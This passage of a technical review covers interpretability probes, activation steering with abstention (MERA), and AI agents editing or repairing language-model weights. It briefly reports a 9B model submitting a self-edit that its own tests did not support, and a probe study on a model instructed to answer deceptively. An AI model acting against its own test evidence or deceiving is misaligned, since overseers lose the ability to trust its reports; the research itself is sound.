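The probe may still depend mostly on vocabulary. It read an average over all the tokens in the prompt, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where that average contains little more than which words occur in the text. The later layers together added less than two points. Comparing the probe with a classifier that only counts words would show how much the language model contributes, but Basu and colleagues don't report such a classifier. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out the same problem with probes for grammatical categories, which may identify individual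 words and get the categories right as a by-product.

### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Even a probe free of these problems would show only that the information is present. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is high when the text describes a dangerous symptom, and the second alone determines whether the reply begins with "Call". A probe can detect every dangerous symptom from the first number, but increasing that number has no effect on the reply. Steering along a probe's direction changes the reply only if later layers use that direction.

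In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features that match a probe overlap with those that affect the model's answer. The probe distinguished true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

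Switching off 16 features from both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random ones. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to 12.2 versus 8.5 percent, so the features that only the probe relied on also affected the answers. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve.

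Information may also be readable at one token but not at another. Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained probes on SAE features from three models to recognise emergencies in 60 cases. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 over the text of the case. At the last token before the answer, the AUROC fell to about 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.80 to 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B, and chance level in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B SAE reconstructs activations with an error of about 34 percent, so it may have lost some of the signal. The drop at the last token could still explain part of the result in Qwen 2.5, where the probe averaged over the whole prompt but the vectors acted on its last token.

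Changing the question format had a much larger effect than changing features. Gemma 3 4B answered 55.0 percent of the cases correctly in multiple choice and 71.7 percent in free text. Reassigning the letters A to D among the options raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 69.8 percent on average. The other two models did somewhat worse in free text, so neither format is better for every model.

As of October 2026, theirs appears to be the only published study that directly addresses the results of Basu and colleagues, and it reaches the same conclusion, that changing features in one layer doesn't correct triage errors. Studies of other tasks have reached similar conclusions. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that directions that can be used to read empathy shifted empathy scores at most partially. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which concerns decisions after gains and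 losses, warns that a readable direction may have no causal connection to the output. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

### Steering only when a probe predicts an error

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, ICML 2025) presented Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), an earlier method that avoids several weaknesses of the triage experiment. MERA predicts how wrong the model will be on each input and steers only as far as that prediction requires, whereas the TSV steers equally hard on every input.

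The method starts with up to 3,000 labelled examples of a task. For each example, the researchers record the activations h at every layer and the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label. They then train one linear probe per layer, with weights w, to estimate the error as w·h.

The user sets a limit α on the estimated error. If w·h is at or below α, MERA leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it adds the shortest vector v that brings the estimate down to α. Movement at right angles to w doesn't affect the estimate, so the shortest vector must lie along w, and solving w·(h + v) = α gives

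v = (α − w·h) w / ‖w‖²

Take w = (0.3, 0.4), for which ‖w‖² is 0.25, and a limit of 0.2. For h = (1, 1) the estimated error is 0.7, and the formula gives v = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (0.4, 0.2), with an estimated error of exactly 0.2. For h = (0.2, 0.1) the estimate is already 0.1, so nothing changes. (Anyone implementing MERA should use this version. A shorter formula in the paper takes a maximum where it needs a minimum, and would steer only the inputs that need no help.)

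MERA does this at every token and every layer. In tests by Hedström and colleagues, that worked better than steering only the best layer or only the generated tokens, which suggests that Basu and colleagues made their vectors less effective by adding them at only one layer and one token. Pretrained SAEs didn't improve the probes, so Hedström and colleagues used ordinary activations.

### When MERA abstains

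A low estimated error doesn't guarantee a right answer, so MERA also checks its limit against real answers. It tries K values of α on N new labelled examples and measures how much each one raises accuracy. It accepts only values whose gain exceeds

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where δ is the risk of a false success that the user will tolerate. Among the accepted values it uses the one with the largest gain. If none passes, MERA never steers the model on that task.

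With 10 values of α, 250 examples and a risk of 1 percent, the gain has to exceed 12 points. Establishing a gain of 2 points would take about 9,500 examples. Hedström and colleagues mention a less demanding alternative, choosing α on one part of the examples and testing only that value on the rest.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and resemble later inputs. It also assumes that each example's score is between 0 and 1, but steering can change the accuracy on one example by −1, 0 or 1. For that range, the same inequality (Hoeffding's) requires a margin twice as wide, about 25 points. The margin is generous in practice, so this problem affects the proof more than the user. More importantly, the guarantee covers only average accuracy on one task. MERA may still make some correct answers wrong, and Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that it could harm unrelated abilities,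 which they didn't test.

### Measured gains

MERA was tested on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and five classification tasks, with answers read in two ways, which makes 60 settings. It improved accuracy in 24 of them, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in two. A second table of results disagrees in places, and shows a loss of 4 points in a setting that the first table lists as unchanged. Steering at a fixed strength was far riskier. One such method, based on probes that classify answers as right or wrong, reduced accuracy to zero in six settings.

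Some of the gains are very large, but the models started from a very low level.

| Task | Model | Before | After | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions on financial news | Llama-3.2-1B | 34 | 69 | 68 |
| Yes/no questions on financial news | Qwen-2.5-3B, chat version | 33 | 69 | 68 |
| Spam detection | Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 89 | 86 |
| Spam detection | Qwen-2.5-3B, chat version | 11 | 89 | 86 |
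| Financial sentiment | Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 55 | 55 |
| Financial sentiment | Qwen-2.5-3B, chat version | 7 | 72 | 55 |
| High-school MMLU | Llama-3.2-1B, chat version | 20 | 46 | 31 |

*Accuracy in percent, and the share of examples with the most common label. The "after" column adds the published gain to the published starting accuracy.*

In the first five rows, MERA brought the model's accuracy to about what it would be if the model always gave the most common label. In spam detection, the Qwen model may have gone from always choosing the rarer label to almost always choosing the common one, which would raise accuracy by 78 points but make nearly every previously correct answer wrong. Accuracy in the last two rows is well above what always giving the most common label would achieve, so MERA can do more than push a model toward that label. On professional-level MMLU questions, it helped only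 one of the six models, by 8 points.

Once the probes exist, calibrating MERA takes between 10 minutes and an hour, and each steered activation then needs only one extra vector addition.

MERA's rule would have rejected the best triage result, a gain of 15 in 144 hazards, or 10.4 points. With five strengths to choose from, the rule requires a gain of 15.5 points. Calibrating on more messages would help, but average accuracy is the wrong score for this task. Qwen judged 86.5 percent of the real messages correctly, while a model that never reported a hazard would be right on 94 percent. Given enough examples, MERA could therefore accept a limit that stops the model from reporting any hazards. Hedström and colleagues suggest that a score suited to uneven classes, such as F1, might work better.

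Basu and colleagues propose leaving the model as it is and using the probe to refer suspicious cases to a person. If the probe maintained its AUROC, this would catch many more hazards than their best vector. A clinic would first have to test it on real messages, and the study contains only 12 hazards from such messages.

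## Repairing endless repetition in a 0.8-billion-parameter model

MERA and the triage vectors act while a model runs, without changing its weights. A lasting edit to the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B had a much larger effect on a different kind of error. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on mathematics problems it often repeats the same reasoning until it reaches the length limit. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra traced these loops to two layers and edited the weights there. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the study, Astra changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

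Takehi and colleagues use the term "weight-space programming" for having a language model edit another network's weights much as a programmer edits code. The model reads the weights, runs tests, and writes new values that it works out itself, without gradient descent.

### The diagnosis and the edit

Astra worked in a Python environment where it could read and change Qwen's weights. It had practice problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, and could run Qwen in up to 50 batches. Of Qwen's first 96 answers, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, so Astra looked for the cause of the repetition. It found a direction in the residual stream associated with repeating, and identified the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 as components that write it. It then changed part of the weights in those two layers to weaken the signal. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the session lasted about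 20.3 hours.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics answers that reach the length limit | 93 | 33.1 |

*All figures in percent.*

The generation settings were the same before and after the edit, according to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. According to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, Takehi and colleagues also published the complete logs and the edited networks, so other researchers can check the result.

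### Weakening one direction in a matrix

The usual formula for weakening what a matrix writes along one direction is

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

W is the MLP's output matrix, u is the direction as a unit vector, and α is the fraction to remove. Each column of W is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream when its activation is 1. The row uᵀW lists the size of each column's component along u, and the formula subtracts α times that component from the column. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models that edit themselves this formula as a ready-made function.

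Take u = (0.6, 0.8), α = 0.5 and an MLP with three neurons.

| Neuron | Column before | Part along u | Column after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (1.5, 2) |
| B | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |
| C | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (0.34, 1.12) |

Neuron A writes only along u, so the edit halves its column. Neuron B writes at right angles to u, so its column stays the same. If all three neurons have an activation of 1, together they write 7.2 units along u before the edit and 3.6 afterwards. Halving neuron A's column alone would change two of the six weights and still remove 2.5 of the 3.6 units that the full edit removes.

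This edit has rank one, like ROME's. ROME's edit targets one subject, while this one affects every input that makes the MLP write along u. That suits a fault like looping, which can occur in any answer.

The published count of 131,072 changed weights does not fit this formula applied to both matrices in full. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each matrix has 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns, so the two hold about 7.3 million weights. The published count is exactly 128 × 1,024, the number of weights in 128 columns, so Astra probably weakened the direction in only 128 neurons, as in the example with neuron A. That would agree with the report that it changed part of the two layers' weights. Rounding can also leave some weights unchanged, but it would be unlikely to produce such an exact multiple.

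### A second team and a different layer

Hu and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, repeated the experiment with the same editor and model. Astra again had 50 requests. Each request could either generate up to 512 answers from Qwen or run Qwen on given texts and return its activations and token probabilities. Astra never saw the test problems.

In the main search, Qwen got 19 of the first 128 problems right, and 111 of its answers reached the token limit. Astra then tried its first edits on 48 problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The original model solved 6 of these. Weakening or removing single attention heads in layers 15 and 23 gave 5 to 9 right answers. Removing a repetition direction from the MLPs of layers 16 to 19, an edit much like MIT's, gave 8. Astra found a successful edit in the MLP of layer 23, the model's last layer.

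Astra built a direction u from the vectors the model uses to score words. It averaged the vectors for five words of doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe", "Perhaps"), subtracted the average for eight words that move an argument forward, such as "Therefore" and "Next", and scaled the result to length 1. It then subtracted u from column 507 of the MLP's output matrix. If neuron 507 has activation a, this edit adds −au to the MLP's output. When a is positive, this makes "Wait" less likely and "Therefore" more likely.

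| Change to column 507 | Right answers out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract u | 20 |
| Add half of u | 0 |
| Set the column to zero | 4 |
| Replace u with a random direction of the same length | 10 |

Setting the column to zero did not reduce the errors, so neuron 507's original output was not causing the loops. The neuron seems to be active at useful moments, and Astra attached a new output to it. The edit therefore counteracts the loops without removing their cause. The random direction also produced 4 of the 14 additional right answers, although Hu and colleagues tried only one such direction, and 48 problems is a small sample.

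Like the change to a last-layer feature in the CRV study, this edit can act only on the score of the next token. Lowering the score of "Wait" during generation might be just as effective, but Hu and colleagues kept the generation settings fixed and did not test this.

Astra confirmed the edit on 1,152 new practice problems. The number of right answers rose from 126 to 484, with 377 answers changing from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong. Those 19 were 15 percent of the answers that had been right before the edit. Some of that loss is chance, because the model samples its words at random and probably would not have gotten all 126 right again in a second run without the edit.

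### Three searches, three edits

On MATH-500 itself, accuracy rose from 8.35 to 37.80 percent. Hu and colleagues then had Astra start again twice from the original weights.

| Search | Change in layer 23 | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main search | one column | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| First rerun | rank-one, whole matrix | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Second rerun | rank-one, whole matrix | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

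All three edits make the model less likely to write "Wait", but under different conditions. The reruns compared activations from early and late in a repetitive answer and made the change depend on the pattern that is stronger later. In the first rerun, Astra had narrower instructions to fix loops for the first 46 of its 50 requests. That may have contributed to the small gain, but a single run isn't enough to establish this.

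The result replicates in that an agent can again greatly reduce the loops, but MIT's edit is in layers 15 and 19, while the Shanghai edits are all in layer 23. Among the Shanghai edits, the one that changed the fewest weights produced the largest gain. Hase and colleagues similarly found that one can overwrite facts at almost any layer. One search may gain anywhere from 5 to 30 points, and MIT's 40-point gain comes from a single session.

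Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches across seven benchmarks and two model sizes. In six of them, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that any edit helped. Four of those six were on Qwen3.5-9B. Astra kept three edits to that model, with gains of 1.85 points on IFEval, 3.03 on SciBench (university science problems) and 1.54 on SciCode (scientific programming). The SciCode gain is one more solved task out of 65.

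The larger 9B model had less to repair, since it already solved 97.70 percent of MATH-500. Results on practice problems also poorly predicted test results. One candidate edit for the 9B model gained 29.69 points on a practice batch but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500. On the 0.8B model, a SciCode edit raised the practice score from 11 to 50 percent, but the edited model still solved none of the 65 test tasks.

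### Finishing an answer and reasoning better

In MIT's experiment, the share of mathematics answers that finished within the limit rose from 7 to 66.9 percent, or about 60 points. Right answers rose by 40 points. Finishing could therefore account for the whole gain, if about two in three of the newly finished answers were right. (Before the edit, slightly more answers were right than finished. Presumably the model had sometimes written its result before it began to loop, and the grader accepted it.)

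Other results also suggest that the edits remove an obstacle without improving the model's underlying reasoning. IFEval mostly tests whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its answer, yet MIT's edit, found using mathematics problems, tripled the score. The main Shanghai edit, also found using mathematics problems, raised the SciBench score by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points from an edit found using SciBench itself. A common obstacle would explain both results. But on 64 problems from the AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the model solved none before or after the edit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the mathematics edit raised accuracy from 25.25 to 28.28 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent.

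One discarded edit made more answers finish without improving the score. Across 3,072 answers to medical exam questions, it reduced the number that reached the length limit from 502 to 296, but correct answers fell from 1,376 to 1,356.

Finishing is useful in itself. Over 1,920 IFEval practice answers, the edited 9B model reached the limit twice instead of 58 times and produced 30 percent less text. It also gave 32 more right answers, fewer than the 56 additional answers that finished.

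The edit may still have improved the reasoning in some answers. A fairer test would stop the unedited model at its first repeated passage, ask for a final answer, and compare that with the edited model's answer. If the scores were similar, the weight edit would be a convenience rather than an improvement in reasoning. Hu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Longer limits and repetition penalties

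Raising the token limit hardly helps the original model, because extra length is useful only to a model that is still making progress. On the 48 problems used to find the edit, the original model solved 6 with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 7 with 32,768. The edited model improved from 20 to 28 with the same increase.

Generation software usually offers penalties against repetition, and Hu and colleagues already used one, a presence penalty of 1.5, both before and after each edit. It lowers the score of every token that has appeared before by the same amount, however often it has appeared. Late in a long answer, nearly every likely word has appeared, so the penalty barely changes which of them scores highest. A frequency penalty, which Hu and colleagues did not include, grows with each repetition and might break the loop, but it would also penalise the digits and symbols that a calculation has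 to reuse.

They didn't include fine-tuning either, so it remains open whether ordinary training on finished solutions would stop the loops as well or more cheaply.

### Edits compared with fine-tuning on simpler tasks

The best comparison with fine-tuning comes from simpler tasks. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked four frontier models to change Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it would do a task, such as finding antonyms, naming capitals or adding 7 to a number, with no examples in the prompt. Each frontier model was given 16 examples of the task. Skianis and Likas also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same examples.

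| Method | Accuracy (percent) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| No change, 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3 | 0 |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 8,512 |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 4.4 million |
| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 374,080 |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 545,664 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to some matrices) | 87.9 | 22 million |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 86.5 | 494 million |

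*Averages over six tasks. The rows for edits count only finished sessions. Weights changed are medians.*

Without examples or edits, the model scored between 0 and 3 percent on each task. The edits match training in accuracy and usually change far fewer weights, but two details weaken the comparison. Some sessions ran out of turns, and scoring every session as it ended lowers Opus 5.5's score to 80.5 percent. The editors also already knew the tasks, and in about half the sessions they wrote extra examples of their own. When Astra was limited to the 16 given pairs, its edits reached 81.0 percent, compared with 86.5 to 88.2 percent for the trained models. Gemini reached 85.8 percent.

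Many of the edits contain neurons that respond to the format of the prompt and add a vector for the task. These edits tend to fail when the format changes. When the request was reworded as a question and answer, accuracy after Fable's edits fell to 13 percent, compared with 48 percent for a trained rank-one update and 89 percent with the examples in the prompt. When Skianis and Likas told Astra that they would test four wordings, its average accuracy over those wordings rose from 32 to 78 percent, but its accuracy on the original wording fell by 9 points.

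The number of weights an edit changed was a fair guide to the collateral damage it caused. Skianis and Likas measured this damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. None of the 44 edits to fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5 percent, but 5 of the 14 edits to more than 10 million weights did. But two of Gemini's edits, which affected only 4,478 weights each, were among those that made the model worse at learning other tasks from examples.

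Skianis and Likas conclude that weight-space programming adds legibility but not accuracy. Legibility helps with finding faults, because one can read what a few neurons do and switch them off again. In 37 of the 47 edits Skianis and Likas took apart, the readable part alone kept at least 90 percent of the accuracy. An agent may not be necessary, since *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes a fixed algorithm that edits weights using only forward passes, in models of up to 27 billion parameters and beyond.

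### Models that edit themselves

In the MIT and Shanghai experiments, a frontier model edited a far weaker one. Fan and colleagues tested whether a model can edit itself. They gave each of four Qwen3.5 models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems, and let it run itself up to 20 times. Only the largest, with 27 billion parameters, improved.

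Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 new mathematics problems, with eight answers generated for each. Here too, errors were often failures to finish. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times before reaching the limit of 16,384 tokens, while the edited model solved it. Fan and colleagues count an answer as right only if its reasoning ends within the limit, so accuracy is again hard to separate from finishing.

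The 9B model ran 18 tests comparing its edited and original weights, then submitted an edit that those tests did not support. Its score on 200 new problems fell from 47.5 percent to zero. The 4B model's edited versions solved none of its test problems, and it withdrew them. The 2B model made no edit, and only 10 percent of the code it wrote ran.

Fan and colleagues infer that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible, but the smaller models had one session each on their own weights, while the 27B model had many. The 27B model's first session also ended without an edit. Most of its later sessions used a shorter answer limit while it was working, which left time for more tests.

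The best edit came from a series of eight sessions in which the software checked each edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In five of the eight, the 27B model withdrew its edit. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose over the series. But every session started again from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones. Three submitted edits would arrive in ascending order by luck one time in six. The check on reserved problems is the more useful lesson, because a similar rule would have stopped the 9B model. (Fan and colleagues also had models repair deliberately damaged copies of themselves, where the cause of the failure is known in advance.)

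### Blocked skills and missing skills

Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets caught in loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8 to 7.7 percent at best. The model made ordinary arithmetic and algebra mistakes, and Astra found no single place where a small edit would remove many of them. They conclude that an edit can remove an obstacle to using an ability the model already has, but may not be able to create an ability it lacks.

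A skill is blocked if the model shows it under some conditions but not under the ones that matter, and missing if no conditions bring it out. Skianis and Likas give an example of a blocked skill. Editors given sixteen worked GSM8K problems changed Qwen2.5-1.5B so that it reasoned before answering, which raised its score from 40.8 to 59.1 percent. The unedited model scored 59.0 percent when the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, so the edit made permanent a behavior that prompting could already produce.

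*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that an agent can also write a missing skill into a model. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, added attention heads and neurons to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it, and in nearly every case left the original weights unchanged. It calculated the new weights without training them on answers. A gate sets the output of almost every new part to zero unless the prompt has the right format.

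Before starting, he defined a skill as missing if the model scored within 5 points of guessing under all three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and reasoning with the algorithm written out in the prompt. In one task, the model had to track objects that people swapped several times and say who ended up with which.

| Objects | Guessing plus 5 points | Qwen's best score without new parts | With new parts |
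|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 17.6 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 19.3 | 18.4 | 99.2 |

*Percentage of right answers. The last column is the average of five sessions on newly generated problems.*

The skill is clearly missing for five objects, but with three the model is so close to the threshold that the label could be wrong. For multiplication, the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits, yet the new parts multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits without an error in the final test. LoRA trained on 25,600 examples, as many as the agent's runs could have included, got 1.3 percent right at the lengths Qwen could not handle before, but it matched the new parts on most of the other tasks.

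It is less certain that Qwen entirely lacked the ability to do long multiplication. It got 0.3 percent right at those lengths when it reasoned step by step, but 59 percent of all its multiplication answers reached the 2,048-token limit. Some of the failure may come from the same obstacle as in Qwen3.5-0.8B. A longer limit would be very unlikely to produce perfect 20-digit products, though, so the new parts surely add some ability.

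The repairs had very few side effects. With five sets of new parts installed, Qwen gave the same answers as before on all 15,845 questions from five other tests. Of 45 sets tested singly, four had small side effects. Adding parts this way is much better than changing existing weights, because the gates keep the additions inactive on other text. Skianis and Likas gave Gemini only a description of the task and a list of numbers, and it wrote arithmetic into the existing weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its circuits for doubling a number and for adding 7 were right on every unseen number. But the doubling circuit raised perplexity from 17.3 to 34, and the adding circuit raised it to more than 750,000, at which point the model could no longer produce ordinary text.

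Rivadeneira Quintero's results show that agents can do more than clear obstacles, but they do not explain how to improve a model like Gemma 3 270M at mathematics. His agent had an exact specification of what each new part had to compute, and for three of the five tasks in the main experiment its manual also described a working algorithm. The new parts respond to only one prompt format. To estimate how much his earlier parts for exact addition could help on GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, he gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a perfect calculator for sums and differences. Its score rose only from 23.5 to 28.25 percent, because a model also has to select the right numbers to add.

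Sessions in the main experiment took a median of 4.5 hours, and 5 of 50 reached the 12-hour limit without producing anything. Before spending that time, a user can try other prompts, worked examples and a longer answer limit. If the model shows the skill under any of these, a small edit may be enough. The user shouldn't leave this judgement to the agent, because *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that agents cannot yet tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

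## Finding the fault in deliberately damaged models

The edits that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping were in different layers, and nobody knows which of them, if any, removed the cause. Damaging a model on purpose avoids this problem. An experimenter changes some weights of a working model, then has an AI agent or a program repair it. Because the experimenter knows what changed, they can score the diagnosis separately from the gain in accuracy.

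Fan and colleagues, who had a 27-billion-parameter model edit itself, give another reason for damaging a model deliberately. When an edit fails to improve an ordinary model, either the editor missed the cause or the weights contain no cause that an edit could remove. In a deliberately damaged model, some edit is known to work, so a failure means the editor didn't find it.

A language model can restore a damaged network's accuracy without correctly diagnosing the fault. In *Mixed Signals* (2026), language models edited damaged networks that classify brain and heart recordings. They recovered accuracy lost to swapped outputs and mirrored electrodes, but no model named either fault in more than 17 percent of its runs.

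### Eight rows of noise

Fan and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 models of four sizes to repair damaged copies of themselves. The intact model did the reasoning but could inspect only the damaged copy's weights and activations. The researchers told it only that some values were corrupt.

In the 27B model, Fan and colleagues damaged eight neighbouring rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 of 64, replacing them with random numbers whose standard deviation was 200 times that of the matrix's own entries. Each row produces one coordinate of the vector that this MLP adds to the residual stream. They had tried weaker noise on 24 easy problems, on which the intact model scored 69.8 percent. The damaged model scored 70.8 percent with noise at 20 times the standard deviation, 66.7 percent at 60 times and zero at 200 times.

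The 27B model found that activations grew sharply with depth and at first treated the earliest layers as the likely source of the fault, but its edits there didn't help. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix it examined by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and at most 162 elsewhere. The model capped every weight beyond 15 times the median in layer 30 and in 19 output matrices from layers 0 to 10.

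| Version of the 27B model | Held-out problems solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 |
| Damaged | 0 |
| Damaged, with all 20 matrices capped | 33.0 |
| Damaged, with only layer 30 capped | 55.0 |
| Damaged, with only the other 19 capped | 0.5 |

The model correctly identified the damaged matrix but also tried to repair undamaged ones, which lowered its score by 22 points. Scoring the diagnosis and the repair separately shows this error.

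Capping left the eight rows random, and their overall size (norm) was still about ten times that of the original rows. This corresponds to noise at about 10 times the standard deviation. The weakest noise in the preliminary test was twice as strong and did no measurable harm, so the model evidently works without meaningful values in eight coordinates of one MLP's output.

The repair also worked on images, although the session used only mathematics problems in text. Over six image benchmarks with 100 problems each, accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, which is 83 percent of the original model's accuracy. On ScreenSpot-v2, where a model must click the right element of a screenshot, the damaged copy scored 0 percent, the repaired copy 89 percent and the original 93 percent. This is good evidence that the edit removed the fault instead of tuning the model to mathematics.

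The smaller models had one session each, on copies damaged in the same way, and restored nothing. Almost all of the 2B model's code failed, and the model never read any weights. The 4B model treated a numerical overflow in its own calculation as a sign of the fault and wrongly identified layer 21 as damaged. The damage was in layer 15. The 9B model came closest. Its code printed the spread of every MLP output matrix, and the damaged matrix had a spread about eight times that of any other. The model didn't mention this, continued by trial and error, and submitted an edit to six unrelated layers.

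However, small models can be repaired. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) tested SmolLM2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which all scored zero after planted damage. One editing method brought SmolLM2 back to 74.5 percent, compared with 76.6 before the damage. Three damaged versions of Qwen2.5 recovered to an average of 29.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 25.7, compared with 45.3 percent originally. Those figures are consistent with two nearly complete repairs and one total failure.

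### Whether a script would do as well

For the noisy rows, a short script should do better than the 27B model. It would compute the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each output matrix, pick the matrix with the highest ratio, and cap its weights at 15 times the median. That edit scored 55.0 percent, compared with 33.0 percent for the model's own repair. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ratio and the cap both come from the model's session. But a scan for rows of unusual size would also have worked, since the damaged rows were more than 200 times their normal size.

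Noise of this kind is also easy to see if it is strong enough to break the model. Even at 60 times the standard deviation, where it barely affected accuracy, the ratio would have been around 420.

Fan and colleagues did not run such a script. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted the same kind of damage in vision models, and a script that set outlying rows to zero recovered 94 to 100 percent of the lost score. They note that the vision models differ too much from the language model for this result to be conclusive, and they recommend running the comparison on the language model.

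Their main experiment concerns faults that occur when people move a vision model between systems, such as colour channels in the wrong order or flipped convolution kernels (small grids of weights that scan the image). An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide whether a model had a fault, then name and undo any fault it found, with at most 50 requests to run the model.

| Models | Agent | Script |
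|---|---|---|
| Repaired, fault types known to the script's authors | 33 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Repaired, five new fault types | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Healthy models wrongly edited | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Li and colleagues wrote the script after studying the agent's solutions, which favours the script in one comparison, and they chose the new faults knowing that the script did not cover them, which favours the agent in the other. They say that five more rules would have let the script repair the new faults too. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, whereas the agent worked out what to test from what it found.

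An agent can sometimes find a fault without a healthy copy of the model. Li and colleagues, for example, added 6 to the score that a detector gives to "background". During training, the gradient for the bias of class k is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the yₖ, so the gradients sum to 0 and the sum of the biases stays near its starting value, about 0. In two of three sessions, the agent found a sum of 6.03, saw that it came entirely from the background class, and subtracted it.

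Of the 162 damaged models in all rounds, the agent diagnosed 124 correctly and repaired 115 of those. It repaired 8 of the 25 it diagnosed partly correctly and none of the 13 it diagnosed wrongly. Finding the fault was usually the difficult part. The exceptions include models with scrambled channels, where the agent knew what had happened but couldn't always recover the original order of the 256 channels.

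Success also depended on knowing what normal activations look like. Many vision networks store the mean and variance of each layer's activations from training, and the first layer that departs from these values usually contains the fault. All 12 faults that the agent missed were in models without a usable record. Nine were in a vision transformer, which stores no such statistics. When Li and colleagues supplied them, the agent repaired 8 of 12 damaged versions instead of 4 and missed none of the faults. Language models such as Llama and Qwen don't store these statistics either, so their faults are probably harder to locate. Anyone who still has the original model can compare its weights with the damaged model's.

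Scripted repairs can also do harm. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model removed all 16 of the planted flaws it had detected in networks of 433 parameters, typically by changing three parameters. A scripted repair that received the broken rule as input fixed all 18 networks, but in 6 of them it also made correct decisions wrong.

### Swapped rows and reversed signs

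An outlier scan can't detect damage that only rearranges the numbers in a matrix. For example, swapping the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) changes neither the largest value nor the median. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) swapped rows or columns of the projector in SmolVLM-256M and LFM2-VL-450M, two small models that answer questions about images. The projector is the matrix that translates image features into input for the language model. Aluguvelly then asked GPT-6 Astra to repair the damage.

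| Fault in SmolVLM | Damaged | After repair, no hint | After repair, kind of fault named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row swaps | 23.4 | 28.1 | 23.4 |
| Column swaps | 57.8 | 62.5 | 76.6 |
| Both | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

*Accuracy in percent. The undamaged model scores 76.6.*

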